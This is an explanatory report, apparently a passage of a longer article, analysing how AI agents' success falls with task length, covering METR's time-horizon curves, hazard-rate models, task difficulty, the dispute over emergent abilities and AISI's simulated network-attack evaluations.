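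The value of k also depends heavily on a few results for very easy tasks. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though the altered results were strictly better. Estimated roughly from the ratio of the two horizons, k would rise from about 0.5 to about 0.75. Occasional failures on very easy tasks therefore account for much of the gap between this model's k and 1, and they may have little to do with how the risk of failure changes many hours into a long task.

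Ord had seen a preliminary version of Hamilton's analysis before METR published results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. The new model had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low k produces a wide gap between the two, so Ord was quite sure that the model's k would be close to the human value. Hamilton instead estimated that its k was near that of other agents, while its overall level of hazard was close to the human one. Ord wrote that he was "pretty puzzled by this" and suspected that the data for any one model were too noisy.

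METR's margins of error support that suspicion. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. At the central estimate, a k of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and a k of 0.37 implies one of 13 minutes. These differ by only a little more than a factor of three, so an error well inside METR's interval could hide the difference.

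Ord came to see the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain. He reported that the Weibull curve puts it at one twentieth of the length that METR's log-logistic curve does, and that the data don't show which is right. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at any data. The factor of twenty depends on exactly how each curve is fitted to the data. If both curves had the same 50% horizon and the same 80% horizon, with the latter one fifth as long, their 99% horizons would differ only about twofold. Even a twofold difference is large for anyone deciding which jobs to give agents without supervision. Hamilton calculates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks, while METR's suite had about 230 in early 2026.

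The choice between METR's curve and the Weibull curve makes little difference in the middle of the range. After a rough correction for errors in the task lengths, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes under METR's curve and 6 hours 49 minutes under the Weibull curve. The corresponding 80% horizons are 76 and 74 minutes.

### Tests on other kinds of task

Ord had left open whether his model would hold outside METR's tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the constant hazard rate on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. They used data from 3,840 attempts at 50 recent problems and measured each problem's length as the geometric mean of its five fastest published human solving times. For each of 22 combinations of model and settings, they sorted the problems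 by length into six groups and fitted an exponential curve to the groups' average success rates.

The curve fitted most models well, with a median R² of 0.92 (1 is a perfect fit). The half-lives ranged from seven minutes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But six points are few, and Holmes and Schmitt left out any group of problems that a model never solved, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A faster decline would have shown up in those groups. The half-lives also depend on how the problems are grouped. GPT-5.4's is 3.8 hours with five groups and 5.0 hours with eight.

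One of their checks, which bears on k, fitted the exponential curve's starting point to the data instead of fixing it at 100% success at zero length. If k were well below 1, success would drop steeply over the shortest problems and then level off, so the best-fitting exponential curve should start noticeably below 100%. The median starting point was 106%, and 18 of the 22 lay between 85% and 115%. The Project Euler results therefore show little sign of the falling hazard rate that Hamilton found in METR's data, although the strongest models' near-perfect scores on the easiest problems would have pulled the starting point towards 100% anyway.

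The good fit doesn't confirm Ord's explanation either. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a Project Euler problem usually depends on one mathematical insight, and little work remains once a solver has found it. Success declined exponentially on these problems even though they don't much resemble a long chain of subtasks. An exponential curve can evidently fit success rates well even when errors don't build up over many steps.

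Results for agents on multi-step tasks are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks in four bands of length and concluded that success falls faster than a constant hazard rate predicts. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Long tasks were about four times as long, so the predicted success rate was 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model achieved only 22%. The average over all ten models, however, fell more slowly than predicted. It dropped from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, compared with a predicted 34%, and then stayed level at 52% on very long ones. Averaging over models of different ability flattens the curve, just as pooling people does, but if failure generally accelerated, the averages should still show some sign of it.

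Mittal (2026) counted steps directly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, using artificial tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. Mittal tested nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. A constant chance of failure per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But Mittal compared this pattern only with a straight line and a sudden drop, so the test could not detect a moderate rise or fall in the hazard rate.

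Mittal also found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and took this to mean that the hazard rate rises. But the hazard rate is the chance of failure among runs that have not yet failed. Once an agent has a wrong balance, its later balances will tend to be wrong too, so the share of correct steps would fall during a run even if the hazard rate stayed constant.

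Another of Mittal's tasks provides better evidence for a rising hazard rate. In this task, an agent follows a hidden chain and has to inspect each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, and 87% of the time with eight. If its hazard rate were constant, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with sixteen links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Other models' results were more erratic. For example, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 7% of the time with four links and 33% of the time with sixteen. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on only about 15 attempts.

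## What a curve of success against task length measures

METR's data record only whether each run passed or failed at the end. Nobody has tracked when agents fail during these tasks, the way a medical trial follows the same patients and records when each one dies. The curve therefore compares runs on nine-minute tasks with runs on different tasks that take people an hour or a day. Success may fall with task length because risk builds up during a long task, or because the longer tasks are harder from the start.

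### The slope of METR's curve

METR's standard curve is log-logistic, and its formula uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4. In the notation of METR's March 2026 note on its modelling choices, with H for the 50% horizon and t for task length,

log-odds of success = β × (log H − log t)

The slope is β, and without the logarithms, the odds of success are (H/t)^β. With a slope of 1, doubling the task length halves the odds, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed on 9% of ten-hour tasks, compared with 0.1% for an agent with the same horizon and a constant hazard rate.

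The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. It equals H divided by 4^(1/β), where H is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1, and about a tenth if the slope is 0.6. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% horizon of 25 minutes, both quoted by tdo, imply a slope of 0.81.

The 80% horizon is therefore read from a curve whose two adjustable numbers both depend on every result. METR pointed out in January 2026 that an agent can do better on tasks it usually fails and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes make the whole curve shallower.

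### How a mix of tasks can imitate a falling hazard rate

Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per hour on half the tasks of every length and 1 per hour on the other half. It succeeds on a task of t hours with probability e^(−0.1t) if the task is of the easier kind and e^(−t) if it is of the harder kind. The last column of the table shows the hazard rate that an analyst would infer from the averages without knowing about the two kinds of task.

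| Task length | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 2% | 34% | 0.12 |
| 8 hours | 45% | 0.03% | 22% | 0.10 |

The apparent hazard rate is 0.55 for the shortest tasks, halfway between the two true rates. By four hours, 97% of the agent's successes are on the easier kind of task, so beyond that length the average success rate falls at nearly the rate for easier tasks. The apparent hazard rate has dropped by more than four-fifths, although no task became safer as the agent worked on it.

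The mixture has a 50% horizon of 1 hour 48 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. These horizons give a log-logistic slope of 0.99 and a Weibull shape k of about 0.8, which is within the range that Hamilton found for leading models. Ord concluded from similar values that the hazard rate declines as a task goes on, but this mixture produces them even though the hazard rate is constant within each of its two kinds of task.

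METR's tasks differ this much. Of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of the mixed tasks, differences between tasks would account for about two-thirds of the variance in outcomes. The true share may be a little lower, because GPT-5 probably could have failed some of the tasks it always solved. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs about half the time.

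Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. For 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same outcome. If runs were independent and task length alone set the chance of success, the figure would be about 60%.

In the extreme case, an agent would solve some tasks every time and the others never. The curve would then show the share of tasks of each length that the agent could solve, and it could still slope down smoothly even though none of the failures were random.

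Zhao showed that if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, a slope below 1 is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. A slope of exactly 1 rules out a falling rate, and a slope above 1 means the rate rises. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues' typical ratio of a fifth therefore implies a slope below 1, which leaves all three possibilities open. Estimates for a single model can fall on either side of 1. Zhao's fit gives GPT-5 a slope of 1.11, while GPT-5's published horizons imply 0.81.

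### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task provides information that the curve lacks. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed in both runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. In the mixture above, both runs of a one-hour task succeed with probability (0.90² + 0.37²)/2, or 48%, which is also the average success rate at two hours.

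If the hazard rate rose during a task, one two-hour run would be riskier than two one-hour runs because its second hour would be more dangerous than its first. A single run as risky as the pair would therefore be shorter than two hours. If the hazard rate fell, two fresh starts would be riskier than one long run, and the equivalent single run would be longer than two hours.

GPT-5's results allow a rough version of the test. It always solved a third of tasks and solved another third in only some runs, so two runs on a task near the 50% horizon would both succeed about 40% of the time. If the hazard rate were constant, success would fall to about 40% at double that horizon. A log-logistic curve based on GPT-5's published horizons reaches 40% sooner, at about 1.6 times the 50% horizon, which suggests that the hazard rate rises.

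Zhao tested two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence, for any model, of a hazard rate that falls within tasks. For all five leading models in the older release, the 95% intervals indicated a rising rate. Merlet Echavarría, whom Zhao cites, had earlier compared single runs with sets of four. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run does, whereas a constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter.

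The evidence for a rising rate is fragile, however. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models showed it when Zhao used all the tasks, but none did when he kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. A fault shared by runs started together, such as a server problem, would also make runs agree and falsely suggest a rising hazard rate. Zhao tried to avoid this by pairing runs from different batches, and three of the five models he could test this way in the newer release still showed a rising rate.

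Even if the result is sound, it could mean either that mistakes make an agent more likely to fail later in the same task, or that the difficulty of METR's tasks for an agent grows faster than the time they take people. Treating the result as a fact about what happens during a task requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task carried on for another hour. That assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

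### The hardest-subtask model

Success can decline with task length even if mistakes don't accumulate. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton offers another explanation, that a longer task is more likely to contain at least one very hard part. As a crude approximation, a task is as hard as its hardest subtask, and an agent that can do that subtask can do the rest.

To turn this into a formula, Hilton draws random numbers. A task draws one number for each of its subtasks, and the largest represents the difficulty of the hardest. The agent also draws some numbers from the same distribution, more of them if it is more capable, and it succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Suppose the agent draws a numbers and the task draws n. Each of the a + n numbers is equally likely to be the largest of all, and a of them belong to the agent, so

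success = a / (a + n)

The odds of success are a/n, where a is the agent's number of draws and n is the task's, one per subtask. If the number of subtasks is proportional to the time t that the task takes people, the odds are H/t, where H is the length of task on which the agent succeeds half the time. This is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. For example, if the agent has 60 draws and the task has one per minute, the agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and a third of two-hour tasks.

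The name comes from the Bradley–Terry model of contests such as chess, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' strengths. In a reply to Hilton, Ord compared the model to a raffle in which each player puts tickets into a hat and the winner is whoever owns the one ticket drawn.

Ord preferred his exponential curve because it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. Hilton's model removes that advantage by predicting the slope. He checked the prediction against METR's fits for 14 AI models and found slopes from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01 and a median of about 0.8. The slope for people was 0.56. Twelve of the 14 AI slopes are below 1, which Hilton expected because errors in the recorded task lengths make a curve shallower. METR later found that its fitting method had made every slope slightly too shallow, so the corrected values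 should be somewhat closer to his prediction.

Accumulating errors can produce the same curve, so the fit is not evidence against them. Suppose each task has a constant hazard rate, and the rates are exponentially distributed across tasks with mean 1/H, so that low rates are common and high ones rare. Average success on tasks of length t is then H/(H + t), which is Hilton's formula.

Repeated runs distinguish the explanations a little better. Hilton's model implies that all runs on a given task have the same outcome if the agent's numbers stay the same from run to run. If the agent draws new numbers each time, six runs on a task at the horizon would all have the same outcome only two times in seven. GPT-5's runs all had the same outcome on about two tasks in three, which is between the two predictions. An agent's abilities seem to stay much the same from run to run, with some luck also affecting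 the outcome.

Hilton considers both his model and Ord's incomplete, since Ord's ignores recovery from small errors and his own ignores failures on subtasks other than the hardest. Ord suggested modeling a task as a series of subtasks, each with its own chance of success, that the agent must complete in sequence. Ord's constant-hazard model is the special case in which all the chances are equal. At the other extreme, a single very hard subtask would largely determine whether the agent succeeds. Hilton agreed that in an ideal model longer tasks would have both more subtasks and harder ones, but he thought the data too noisy to fit the extra parameters.

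### Difficulty at a given length

Examiners have long used item-response theory to separate a question's difficulty from a student's ability. It estimates both together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, applied it to METR's tasks and found that their difficulty varied widely. A sizable share were as hard for AI models as typical tasks about 22 times as long.

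The spread in difficulty matters more for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks of typical difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are as hard as typical tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a quarter as long. On one-hour tasks, the agent then succeeds on 20% of the hard half and 80% of the easy half, which still averages 50%. On 15-minute tasks, it succeeds on 50% of the hard half and 94% of the easy half, which averages 72%. The average falls because success on typical 15-minute tasks was already close to its maximum, so the easy tasks raise it by only 14 points while the hard tasks lower it by 30.

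Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty but 48 seconds on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss at first described METR's horizons as applying to tasks of typical difficulty and called them roughly ten times too long. METR's researchers replied that their curve already includes hard tasks because it uses every run on every task of a given length, and Moss accepted that the description was wrong.

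They still disagreed about the size of the effect. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty. People had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the guesses matter a great deal.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether difficulty rises steadily with task length, as METR's curve assumes. They replaced the straight line between log task length and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, and used the same spline for every AI model. Difficulty rose almost in a straight line over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Their version predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than a strong version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they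 tried, though the improvement for most individual models was within the margin of error.

This flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard rate per minute. At a constant rate, an agent that succeeded on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks, since 0.9¹⁵ is 0.21. The flat stretch may reflect the particular tasks METR included at those lengths more than how agents fail. Either way, task length in that range is a poor predictor of whether an agent will finish.

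It also means that, on METR's scale, improving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects models of the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the spline and METR's curve nearly coincide.

Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model a single score for overall ability and converted the scores to METR's scale. The converted scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's numbers may be a better guide to which models are more capable, and by how much, than to the length of task each model can finish half the time.

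Outside METR's suite, task length can be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a task takes humans is only weakly related to AI success in video understanding. METR also notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of the freelance software jobs in its SWE-Lancer test and a model's success, though price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. In such fields, a time horizon would mean little even if one could calculate it.

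### How much the horizons depend on the analysis

The METR note of March 2026 addressed a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, which had included a term that penalised steep curves and so made all the curves slightly too shallow. For a strong agent, whose 50% horizon lies near the long end of the task collection, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak agents, and it had generally lowered 80% horizons.

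Unexpected failures on easy tasks distort the slope in the same direction. METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. Each result adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. A failure adds 0.7 where the curve predicts 50% success, but 6.9 where it predicts 99.9%. A few odd failures on one-minute tasks can therefore outweigh many results on long ones, and the fitted curve becomes shallower to give those failures a higher probability. This is how Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon could fall by three hours when METR changed its failures on the shortest tasks to successes.

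METR tried several remedies, such as giving all models the same slope, using curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and drawing smoothed averages without assuming a formula for the curve. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The table shows some results for Claude Opus 4.6, rounded or calculated from METR's percentages where necessary.

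| Analysis for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every model | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, corrected for errors in task length | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The horizon is lower on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a handful of published machine learning problems in RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on these problems than Claude Opus 4.5, and on one of them the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. A model may have seen published tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these, and Opus 4.6 is strong at this kind of optimisation work in general. METR concluded that a small number of tasks can change a horizon by hours.

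Changing the collection of tasks had an even larger effect on the estimates for some models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR regards the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Errors in the task lengths are harder to assess. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, because an extreme value in noisy data is often extreme partly by chance. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

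METR also added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons responded, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon should be cut by 25 to 40%, but the method is very imprecise. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's.

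### Failures on easy tasks and the 99% horizon

METR's use of a log-logistic curve assumes that the failure rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested leading models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model sees a photograph of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the test can measure whether a model answers correctly every time as well as whether it can answer correctly at all.

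The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% of answers right on a single try. With four tries per family, they were right at least once in every family, so they had the necessary ability. But they were right all four times in only 85.8% of families on average. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all four would be right 89% of the time, so occasional random errors could explain most of the shortfall. Outcomes near an agent's time horizon, by contrast, depend largely on which task it gets.

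The error rates don't apply directly to METR's tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed its original version in four tries, so the collection overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, while METR's tasks are mostly programming. The models also answered in a single turn, with no tools and no chance to notice mistakes.

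A small failure rate that persists even on trivial tasks would still matter far more for the 99% horizon than for the 50% horizon. One of METR's alternative curves multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. With a slope of 1, this change halves the 99% horizon and barely changes the 50% horizon.

The standard curve produces implausible horizons at 99% success. The 99% horizon is H divided by 99^(1/β), and the table applies this formula to three models' published horizons.

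| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied slope | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 1.01 | 38 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.59 | 19 seconds |

Taken at face value, the figures show that the 99% horizon halved while the 50% horizon grew twelvefold. Some of the decline may be due to differences between the versions of METR's task suite and fitting method used for the figures. But a few failures on very short tasks could also produce it, and some of those failures may come from faulty tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as those at 50% and 80%. It may be right, but the agreement between the 50% and 80% trends is weak evidence, because both are calculated from the same two-parameter curve.

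METR's November 2026 update added tasks far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America, but these won't settle the 99% horizon, which depends on short tasks. METR estimates that measuring it would take about 300 diverse tasks at each length. A simple calculation gives a similar number. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, so 300 straight successes would be reasonable evidence of a rate above 99%. Running 30 tasks ten times each would be much less informative, because runs on the same task often have the same outcome.

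For an agent with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour work week, a constant hazard rate would put the 99% horizon at 35 minutes. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 would put it at about one minute, and an agent that fails more than 1% of trivial tasks would have no 99% horizon. METR's data are not sufficient to tell which of these is right. A company that needs one job done reliably can instead run the agent on several hundred varied examples of that job and count the failures. The result would hold only for that job, but it would not depend on the shape of a curve.

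## How quickly success rises on a task of fixed length

A company that repeats such a test with each new model will see success on that task climb from near zero towards 100%. Under the formula pⁿ, the climb could be abrupt. On a 100-step task, an agent with 95% step accuracy succeeds less than 1% of the time. Success then rises from 10% to 90% as step accuracy goes from about 97.7% to 99.9%, so a chart of success against step accuracy is nearly flat until step accuracy approaches 100%, where it rises steeply.

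Those last two points of accuracy take about 16 months to gain if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is close to the recent pace. The error rate has to fall from about 2.3% to 0.1%, a 22-fold cut. With a constant hazard rate, each halving of the error rate doubles the time horizon, so this takes about 4.5 doublings. The table shows the 100-step task over a little more than two years.

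| Months | Step accuracy | Success on the 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.2% | 0.01% |
| 3.6 | 95.5% | 1% |
| 7.2 | 97.7% | 10% |
| 10.8 | 98.9% | 32% |
| 14.4 | 99.4% | 56% |
| 18.0 | 99.7% | 75% |
| 21.6 | 99.86% | 87% |
| 25.2 | 99.93% | 93% |

Each success rate is the square root of the one above it, so one doubling can add at most 25 percentage points, when success rises from 25% to 50%. If the error rate is constant throughout a task, a steady fall in that rate could not take an agent from never finishing the task to always finishing it within a single doubling.

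Success on a longer task rises from low to high within a narrower band of per-step accuracy, but the rise takes just as long. For 1,000 steps, the band runs from about 99.77% to 99.99%, which is again a 22-fold cut in errors and 4.5 doublings. At this pace, the rise starts about a year later.

The other two curves give slower rises. Under a Weibull curve, success depends on (t/H)^k, which must still fall 22-fold for success to rise from 10% to 90%. If k is 0.6, each doubling of the horizon H divides that quantity by only 1.5, so the rise takes 4.5/0.6, or about 7.4 doublings. Under METR's log-logistic curve, the same rise requires the odds of success to increase 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which is 6.3 doublings of the odds. The number of horizon doublings is 6.3 divided by the slope.

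| Curve | Doublings from 10% to 90% | Months, doubling every 3.6 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 4.5 | 16 | 31 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 7.4 | 27 | 52 |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 6.3 | 23 | 44 |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 10.6 | 38 | 74 |

### Why one task can switch faster than the average

Researchers fit these curves to average success over many tasks, and success on a single task may rise faster than the average. If hazard rates are constant within each task but exponentially distributed across tasks, the average follows a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. The average then takes 23 months to rise from 10% to 90%, while success on each task takes only 16 months. The average rises more slowly because the agent starts to succeed on the easier tasks well before the harder ones.

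The gap is wider if a task depends on one skill that the agent either has or lacks. Success on that task could go from 0% to 100% with a single release, while the average across tasks would still rise gradually as successive models acquired the skills for different tasks. Many of METR's tasks seem to be near this extreme, since GPT-5's repeated runs on the same task so often had the same outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 always solved the RE-Bench problem that Claude Opus 4.5, released about three months earlier, never solved.

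The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' average success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. Success on a single task with a constant hazard rate would rise that much in 1.7 doublings, or about 14 months at the eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025. The average took between a year and a half and two years. This is slower, as expected, but both dates are too vague for a close comparison.

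### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden success before anyone measured time horizons. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

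Another example was a test of word meaning on which even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers had suggested a different kind of model might be needed, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in design. If useful abilities could appear this way, dangerous ones might too, and tests of smaller models would give no warning.

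Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and three models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. But if only a perfect answer counts, the score is pⁿ, with each digit as a step, and it rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

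To test the idea, they gave two kinds of arithmetic problem to four models of the GPT-3 family and scored the same answers in two ways. As model size increased, performance jumped when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly under token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that must be changed to correct the answer. They also tested the models on many more questions and found that even the smallest were sometimes exactly right. Those models had appeared to score zero partly because earlier tests were too small to detect rare successes.

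Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests with 39 preferred ways of scoring. Two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grading gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as the most likely and none otherwise. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with a measure that accounts for the model's confidence in each option, the jumps disappeared.

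Errors don't compound in a multiple-choice answer, so pⁿ cannot explain jumps in multiple-choice accuracy. These jumps come from a cut-off in the marking. A model's confidence in the correct option may rise gradually, but its mark changes from zero to one when that confidence exceeds its confidence in every wrong option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general version of this mechanism, in which a smoothly rising score crosses a fixed threshold. Average accuracy over many questions will jump only if the model crosses the threshold on many of them at about the same model size.

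Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They thought scoring was at best part of the explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

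Even under all-or-nothing scoring, success rises from 10% to 90% only if the error rate falls about 22-fold. If horizons grow with training compute as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, that takes roughly 900 times as much compute. Such a rise would span several generations of models, although it looks steep on a chart covering many orders of magnitude. If an ability went from rare to reliable when a model only doubled in size, the error rate per token must itself have fallen abruptly.

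Jason Wei replied to the criticism in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also knew of no substantial evidence that a smooth score on small models could predict when a larger one would pass the exact test. Even scores that are usually smooth could change abruptly. On a task of transcribing phonetic symbols, the probability that models gave to the right answer also changed direction sharply at a certain model size.

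Wei's first point is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' account, since accuracy on whole sums can rise quickly even when accuracy on individual digits improves smoothly. They disagreed more about whether anyone could predict the rise. A smooth measure helps predict it only if one knows what value corresponds to success, and in 2023 Wei considered that an open question.

Later work found some jumps that a change of scoring doesn't remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point. These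 results show that real jumps are possible, but because they are for specific problems or small models, they don't show how common such jumps are in large models.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scoring smooths some jumps and leaves others. In some experiments, researchers train the same model many times from different random starting points, and the runs fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it, even though the average over all runs changes gradually with model size. Similarly, performance on a single task can jump while the average over many tasks changes gradually. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested.

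### Steps completed in simulated network attacks

Sums and multiple-choice questions are much shorter than the work agents do. AISI has published results for a long task scored both by steps completed and by complete runs. The task, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second exercise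 that the April version had never finished, in three of ten attempts.

The completion rate was zero for every model until April, although the step counts showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. The constant-hazard model, which assumes that every step is equally likely to end a run, can convert one measure into the other. It gives a step accuracy of about 95.3% for an average of 16 steps and 97.6% for an average of 22. The error rate roughly halved, so the horizon on this exercise roughly doubled in about two months. Before Mythos Preview, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months on its shorter cybersecurity tasks.

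The same step accuracies predict that Opus 4.6 should have finished 22% of its runs and Mythos Preview 46%, but they finished 0% and 30%. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, since an agent with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. Still, both models finished less often than predicted, as one would expect if a few steps were much harder than the rest and stopped many runs.

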